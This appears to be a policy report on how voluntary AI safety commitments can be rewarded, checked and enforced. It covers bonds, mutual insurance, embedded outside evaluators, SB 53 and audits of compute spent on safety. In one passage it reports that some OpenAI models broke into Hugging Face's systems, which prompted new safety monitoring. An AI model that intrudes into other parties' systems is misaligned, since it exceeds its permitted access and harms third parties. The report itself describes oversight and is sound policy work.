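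**Purchasing.** China and Russia require the AI infrastructure that the state buys to include a share of local content, and India does the same in public tenders for compute. A government could similarly require suppliers to use a set share of their compute for safety or to pay data workers a minimum wage. Buyers can write such terms into a contract without a new law. But a developer that sells mostly to private customers may prefer losing the contract to meeting its terms, and a government that depends on one supplier's model may be reluctant to cancel that supplier's contract.

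Canada subsidises access to cloud computing, Japan has publicly funded AI supercomputers, and India offers subsidised chips. These programmes mostly serve researchers and smaller companies. The risk of losing access could give a start-up a strong reason to keep a promise, but a frontier developer that spends billions on its own chips has little use for these programmes.

**Sites and permits.** An American scheme announced in January 2025 offered AI companies leases on federal land with rapid access to clean power, if they bought an "appropriate share" of American-made semiconductors. Britain's AI Growth Zones are also meant to speed up the building of data centres. Faster approval could be a large reward for a frontier developer. If a new data centre would earn $50 million a month in profit, getting permission six months earlier is worth up to $300 million. However, the company receives the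 whole reward before it has to keep most of its promises. A government would need a way to take something back, such as a lease that continues only if the company meets its target every year.

**Limits on liability** have long been used as a reward in nuclear power but are mainly a proposal for frontier AI. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, and the government agreed to cover excess losses from a major accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, notes that the Act also caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it.

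A liability cap could be worth a great deal to an AI developer, but it also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. If an accident could do $20 billion of damage and the developer would pay only the first $2 billion, its financial incentive to prevent the accident is based on only a tenth of the harm. The policy would improve safety overall only if the conditions for receiving the cap added more safety than the cap removed.

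### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union already offers frontier developers a reward for following a voluntary code, which is an easier way to show that they obey the law. The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can sign the code, published in July 2025, and demonstrate compliance by following it. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

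Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that haven't signed must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would lose these advantages and the Act would still apply to it. No such law backs the White House or Seoul commitments if a company abandons them.

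Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must also give the people who manage serious risks appropriate staff, money, information and compute, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). "Appropriate" is no more precise than the Seoul text's "sufficient resources", but under the code the Commission can dispute a company's judgement.

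Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). At its second-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $46 billion, and 3% of that is about $1.4 billion. If a company of this size could save $80 million by neglecting its duties, a 6% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. If it expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to be almost 60%.

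That may be hard to achieve with a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) complains that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

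The fines are for breaching the Act, whether or not a company has signed the code, so leaving the code does not itself lead to a fine. Signing mostly gives a company less paperwork and more certainty, which is probably worth far less than $1.4 billion. The reward for signing is therefore weak, although the law behind the code is strong. The code could also repeat the British mistake if the Commission accepted less from signatories than the Act requires.

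### Performance bonds

A company that provides a performance bond puts up its own money, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, and loses that security if it breaks its promise. Construction companies often provide these bonds so that a customer gets paid if they fail to finish a building. The company can also put the money in escrow, where an independent third party holds it under written instructions about when to return it. Electricity tariffs with minimum payments for data centres have a similar effect, because a company pays even if it doesn't use the power it asked for.

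The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 Accord don't require a bond. Suppose the developer with the $80 million promise deposited $200 million for a year. Even if it kept the promise, losing the use of the money might cost it $12 million after interest. If it broke the promise and had a 50% chance of being caught, it would lose another $100 million on average. A bond is a good costly signal because it is much cheaper for a company that intends to keep its word.

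A bond can also stop promises from lapsing unnoticed, as many corporate climate targets did. Its instructions can require the company to forfeit the money unless an auditor confirms success by a certain date, so a company that reports nothing still loses it.

An auditor who received the forfeited money would have a reason to fail honest companies, and competitors who received it would have a reason to make false accusations. Giving it to a fund for independent safety research, for example, would be safer. Companies won't risk $200 million on something they can't control, so a bond works better for a promise to spend compute than for a promise that no model will ever cause an accident.

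A bond gives a company no new reason to join. A developer might volunteer one to win the trust of customers or staff, but many would also need a reward. A government could, for example, offer faster permits only to companies that post a bond, which would solve the problem of giving the reward too early.

### Mutual insurance and the nuclear industry

In mutual insurance, the members of an industry own the insurer and share each other's losses. A careless member costs the others money, so they have a reason to inspect it and charge it more.

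American nuclear utilities combined mutual insurance with peer inspections. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards and sends teams to evaluate plants. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO a form of self-regulation through peer review and says utilities supported it because the actions of any one of them affect all the others. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, named for this shared dependence, describes how the industry transformed its safety standards after the accident, and treats its self-regulation as a surprising success.

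Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) explains. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A utility whose plant gets poor results can therefore expect to pay more, and a utility that left INPO would lose its cover.

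The threat of losing insurance would probably matter more to AI developers than a discount on premiums. If a developer paid $50 million a year for insurance and a good inspection earned it a 20% discount, it would save $10 million a year, far too little to justify $80 million of safety work. Losing insurance could cost it much more, but only if the law, lenders or large customers required it to be insured.

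After the 2010 BP oil spill, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling that might have shared its evaluations with insurers and regulators (Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*).

The INPO model may fit AI less well. American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by showing each other how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they would probably need independent inspectors. A reactor accident also destroys an expensive plant that the utility wants to insure, while an AI accident may mostly harm other people. Insurers would have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", a difficulty that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also enforced binding rules throughout INPO's work,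 so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to self-regulation.

### Strict terms and small memberships

The main objection to all these designs is that companies can refuse to join, and fewer will join as the target gets stricter and the stake gets larger.

The important measure is the additional investment across the whole industry, which depends on how much of the industry joins and how much more the members spend. The table compares three hypothetical programmes for safety compute.

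| Programme | Members' share of the industry's research compute | Additional safety compute, as a share of members' research compute | Additional safety compute, as a share of the industry's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and lax | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Small and strict | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Small and strict, but members already spent most of what it requires | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |

If the strict programme adds 4% among its members, it adds more overall than the lax one when those members have more than 12.5% of the industry's compute. It adds less if it mainly attracts companies that were already doing the work, even if its terms look demanding. It can also add less if customers leave the members for cheaper competitors. If the members' share of compute fell from 30% to 10%, the strict programme would add only 0.4% across the industry.

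Counting members can be misleading when companies differ greatly in size. Fewer than 10% of eligible companies joined the Swedish programme, but they used 85% of the eligible electricity. For a company using only 10 gigawatt-hours a year, the tax relief was worth €5,000, less than the cost of the energy management system. The companies that stayed out were mostly small, so the programme missed little of the possible savings. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, so a strict programme might need only four or five members to cover most of the compute, though each refusal would then matter more.

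Safety is a harder case than energy or wages, because one careless developer may cause most of the danger. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a fifth has an 8% chance. A strict programme that halves the risk at two of the careful developers lowers the total risk by about half a percentage point. A lax programme that cuts everyone's risk by a tenth lowers it by about one point, mostly because it includes the fifth developer. With data workers' wages, a large raise at two companies helps their workers whatever other companies do.

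A large, lax programme can also weaken demand for regulation. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes reduced this demand most when a whole industry had joined.

How much a refusal matters also depends on what happens to companies that refuse. The AI Act still applies to Meta even though it didn't sign the EU code. In Britain, plants outside the agreements paid the full levy and cut their electricity use more than members did, so a stricter scheme with fewer members might well have saved more energy.

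## Checking and enforcing voluntary promises

Fines, rewards and bonds work only if somebody can find out whether a company kept its promise. A company can report on itself, pay an auditor, or open its records to someone who doesn't depend on it for money. Some of these checks are more trustworthy than others, and few measure additional investment.

### What a check can establish

A developer might spend $2 billion a year on research compute and promise to use 10% of it for safety. If it reports on itself, outsiders have to rely on its spending figures and its definition of safety. A detailed report is still useful, because staff can contradict a false figure more easily than a vague assurance.

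A paid auditor can compare the report with the company's records and might find, for example, that 3 of the 10 percentage points went on ordinary product work. But the company can replace the auditor next year, and it usually decides what the auditor examines. If the company asks the auditor to check only that it has a procedure for reserving compute for safety, the auditor can honestly certify the procedure even in a year when the safety teams got very little compute. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from that certificate about how much the company invested.

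An independent auditor has less reason than the company to overlook relabelled spending. It can establish total spending fairly well, but it can estimate only roughly how much of it is additional, because it would have to infer from earlier budgets and plans what the company would have spent anyway.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The law required polluting plants to hire auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke. The true figure was 59%. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to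 report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful test of outside checks because it ran for years without them before making them compulsory. The industry created it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and safety. They sent confidential assessments of their own progress to the association, which had no explicit sanctions for members that fell behind.

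*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions", because some companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

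Selection bias could have distorted this comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a company would join partly from the characteristics of its other plants, which should influence the company's decision without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The method fails if a company's other plants do directly affect pollution at the one being studied, for example because they share a budget for cleaner equipment.

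The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of roughly 69%. So the programme apparently changed how companies behaved, even without outside checks. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. If so, AI companies may need less checking on promises that protect their own business, such as securing model weights against theft, than on promises that mostly protect other people.

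Criticism of the programme helped to change it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's head said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

Two studies found no statistically significant effect of that certification requirement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other chemical plants, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have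 missed a modest improvement. It also measures only what certification added to the programme, which may already have prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent.

Certification may have failed because the auditors checked management systems. A company can pass by setting goals, assigning responsibilities and keeping records, even if it buys no new equipment. But audits for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also check management systems, and *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that American manufacturing plants improved their environmental performance after adopting the standard. Those plants had already been performing better than plants that didn't adopt it. Responsible Care required every member to be certified, including those that would have preferred to avoid it, which may partly explain the different results.

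Pooled studies of different programmes also show mixed results. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) combined earlier results covering more than 30,000 firms. Overall, participants improved no more than non-participants, and the programmes that let firms monitor themselves did worst. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 relevant studies of labels that certify products as sustainable. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found benefits.

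King later argued that outside checks must be backed by pressure on companies to comply. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he found that effective programmes use campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. An audit that finds a failure achieves little if the company loses nothing when it is reported.

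### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began giving outside evaluators much deeper access in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei had likened Anthropic's promised evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and desks. In November, OpenAI also gave deeper access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

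The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What they can see | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no end date announced | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Non-public information, though Anthropic can't veto the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
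| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | A handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected tests of their behaviour | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce is also taking no payment, while OpenAI covers the cost of compute, equipment and workspace.

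Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the arrangement over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 0.4% of its annualized mid-2026 revenue. Few AI commitments come with a figure that large, but an expectation is weaker than a promise, and some of the money may go to testing that Anthropic would have paid for anyway.

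Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a business relationship to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. The Gujarat experiment supports this view, since its more honest auditors were paid from a central fund.

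### What the first reports revealed

METR's early reports show that an outsider can learn things a company's own publications leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

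The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in emphasis. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Readers of the public version couldn't have known that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two.

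However, readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

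In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had weaker rights because Anthropic could veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. They had seen only the company's internal report, whereas the later team saw far more. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but also more that the company wants to keep secret.

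Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator checking a promise to devote 10% of compute to safety might therefore have to withhold the amounts. The evaluator could still say whether the company had kept the promise, if the company had agreed in advance to let the answer be published either way.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September, Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must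 involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. That rule may well deter staff from reporting a broken promise. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz compared Goodfire's work to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

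The White House Accord of 2026 requires less than either company has offered, since a brief visit with no published findings would apparently satisfy it. OpenAI presents its programme as a way of meeting the Accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. But the better features of these arrangements probably come more from the companies' own promises and the evaluators' bargaining than from the Accord.

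*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. Gyges also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold suggests that friendships haven't silenced it. But Anthropic could end METR's access if the reports became too embarrassing, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending access would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation.

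Another problem is that companies make few structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify, so auditors have little to audit (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). If companies made promises about resources, auditors could at least count chip-hours.

### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A company can break the law by making a false promise, even if the promise was voluntary. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC generally considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

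The FTC has enforced a voluntary programme in this way before. Under the Safe Harbor framework, which ran from 2000 to 2015, American companies could promise to follow certain privacy principles and then lawfully receive personal data from Europe. The FTC brought 39 cases connected with the framework. Most were against companies that had claimed to be members when they weren't, often because their certification had lapsed. Only a few concerned how a company handled data. It is easy to check whether a company is on a list, but finding out whether it has kept its promises usually takes an investigation.

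Applying the same law to AI safety promises would be harder. The FTC would have to show that a promise mattered to customers, and many people who use a chatbot to write emails have never heard of its maker's safety framework. The case would be stronger if a business customer had chosen a supplier for its safety record. A vague promise such as "we intend to test thoroughly" is also very hard to disprove, whereas "we test every model for eight weeks" is false if the company tests for two. A company can also usually change a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without deceiving anyone.

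Penalties often come late because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It can impose an order, which sometimes requires regular outside assessments, and seek fines if the company violates it. In 2012, the FTC finalized an order settling charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

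California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with safety promises more directly. It applies mainly to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about how well they follow the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise unnoticed. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and who may be the most likely to know that a company has broken a promise.

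A company can still decide how demanding its framework is. The state can hold it to a promise of 10% of its compute for safety, but has little to enforce if the company promises only "appropriate resources".

SB 53's fines are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. In mid-2026, Anthropic was earning that much about every eleven minutes. A developer that saved $80 million by breaking a promise would still be $79 million better off after one maximum fine, even if it were certain to be caught. To deter that developer, the state would need to prove more than 80 violations, or most of the deterrence would have to come from bad publicity.

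An early dispute showed how much the wording of a commitment matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to such models if they could also act independently for long periods. The allegation was not an enforcement action, and a court might accept either reading.

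### Statements to investors

Investors can sue for more than California can under SB 53, because their losses can run into billions. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so the full range of American securities law now applies to it. Investors can sue over a false statement about something important to the value of the shares, though they usually have to show that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth. They generally don't have to show this for false statements in the document that accompanies an initial public offering, and the special legal protection for forecasts and plans doesn't cover such offerings.

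Mining companies have paid large settlements over their promises about safety. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. In 2019, a dam owned by the Brazilian company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Vale of misleading investors about its dams before the collapse, partly in its sustainability reports, and Vale settled for $55.9 million.

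Both cases followed a disaster. Shareholders have a claim only if they lose money, and a company that secretly saves $80 million on safety may make them richer for years. Investors' lawsuits therefore give a company a reason to avoid accidents and exposure, but they only indirectly enforce a promise to invest. These lawsuits would help data workers even less, because their low wages raise profits unless a scandal drives customers away.

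Some of the clearest AI enforcement cases so far have been about what products do. In 2024 the FTC reached a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The same year, two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Regulators could check these claims against the product, but they would need access to internal accounts to check a claim about safety spending.

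### Whether legal risk makes companies promise less

If companies can be penalized for breaking promises, they may make fewer. Nike similarly disclosed less after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it over its statements about working conditions in suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's false advertising laws could apply to those statements, and Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public. It settled the case in 2003 for $1.5 million. In 2005 it resumed reporting and published a list of its factories, so the lawsuit may have reduced its disclosure only temporarily.

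Securities law offers broader evidence for the objection. High-technology firms issued more forecasts after Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over them in 1995, according to *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001). Company lawyers probably treat promises to spend money about as cautiously as profit forecasts, though the two differ.

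On the other hand, thousands of companies joined the Safe Harbor framework even though the FTC could enforce it, because joining let them receive data from Europe. Legal risk seems to discourage promises most when companies get little in return, which is one reason to combine enforcement with government rewards.

Companies may also respond by making their promises vaguer. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over corporate ethics codes because they treat the codes as aspirations, which gives companies a reason to avoid specifics. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but the framework doesn't have to include numbers. Google DeepMind made its danger threshold harder to enforce when it removed the "2x" figure, though there is no evidence that it did so because of legal risk.

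A smaller promise can still add more safety investment than a larger one if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose the developer with $2 billion of research compute would promise 10% for safety if nobody could sue, and 8% if somebody could. It would spend 6% anyway, so keeping the unenforceable promise would add $80 million a year, and keeping the enforceable one would add $40 million. If the company has a 90% chance of keeping the enforceable promise, the expected addition is $36 million. The unenforceable promise would add more than that only if the company had more than a 45% chance of keeping it.

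## Safety: committing compute, money and time

The best-known promise to spend a definite amount on AI safety is still the one OpenAI made in July 2023. The company set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

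Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%.

Even so, it is hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. The company didn't publish how much compute it had secured, and "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The promise covered four years and set no minimum for any single year, so OpenAI could have supplied 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth. In May 2024 it still had more than three years left.

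OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about which teams the compute was for. The announcement had linked it to the new team's work, but OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. Under that interpretation, OpenAI could count projects that other teams had planned before July 2023. Nobody outside the company was responsible for checking whether it had kept the promise under either interpretation.

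The words "to date" also made the 20% a fixed amount, which matters less as a company grows. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of what it had in July 2023 would be about 0.7% of what it had three years later. A fifth of its chips was still a lot to give up in 2023, and the promise would have been a substantial commitment if the team had received them at once.

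In 2024, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The call came from outsiders, and no frontier developer appears to have promised that much.

### What two figures from 2026 measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

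Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company left out any work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen what people ask a model to do. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage understates the effort.

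That last point matters for any comparison with the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues wanted, which applied to whole budgets. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers' salaries. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the salaries, it gets about 11% of the combined budget.

OpenAI introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work after some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

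Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes more than three times as much to safety. Anthropic's figure is the share of all its research compute that goes to safety research. OpenAI's is the extra compute used to monitor its own systems, measured against only part of its work. If that part uses a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring adds 2% to the total, and if it uses half, monitoring adds 10%.

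OpenAI's figure comes closer to measuring additional investment, because it compares the cost of the same work with and without monitoring. Anthropic's 6% includes safety research that the company would presumably have done whatever it had promised. But OpenAI had strong reasons to monitor its models after the break-in, so it might have paid the extra 20% without any commitment.

Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still held, 6% of research compute would be worth roughly $1.4 billion a year. Each further percentage point would cost about $240 million a year, and raising the 6% to a third would cost an extra $6.6 billion a year.

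### How to make a compute share checkable

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But Anthropic's own records are not yet detailed enough for an audit. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

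News outlets also reported another figure in the same publication differently. IT之家 says that safety made up about 12% of the research that AI itself carried out, while EconoTimes says that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all research compute. If a commitment used such a figure without defining it, the company and its critics could honestly disagree about whether it had been met.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method that would give auditors something to work with:

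1. **Log.** The company records every job that runs on its chips and how many chip-hours it uses. For a research job, the record includes the owner, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customers' requests, it includes the model and whether the conversation later feeds into training.
2. **Classify.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. It then uses AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
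3. **Disclose.** It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities. Projects that use more compute are more likely to enter the sample.
4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample could catch substantial mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category belonged elsewhere, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would fall to about 45%. An outsider would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's description.

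Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish these figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where a false statement could be much more expensive. They expect this to make chief executives check the numbers more carefully, since an executive may not know about every project.

The proposal gives example figures for how a company might divide its compute now, and how it might do so if it shifted compute away from capabilities. The figures are not measurements of a particular company, and they add up to slightly less than 100%.

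| Use of compute | Without a shift | With a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the left-hand column, research that doesn't improve capabilities gets 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute, the same share as in Anthropic's estimate. In the right-hand column, it gets 11% of all compute but about 37% of research compute. A pledge therefore has to specify whether its percentage is of all compute or of research compute.

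A company could also raise safety's share of its research compute without doing any more safety research. If it kept safety at 4% of all compute and cut capabilities research from 64% to 12%, safety would make up a quarter of its research compute. The cut may be worthwhile because it would slow the development of more capable models, but a promise to increase safety research should set a minimum share of total compute for that research, or a minimum number of chip-hours that grows each year.

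### Deciding what counts as safety

The weak point of this method is classifying the work. Software can record how long a chip ran, but someone has to judge what the work was for, and much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might prevent accidents and also make the model easier to sell.

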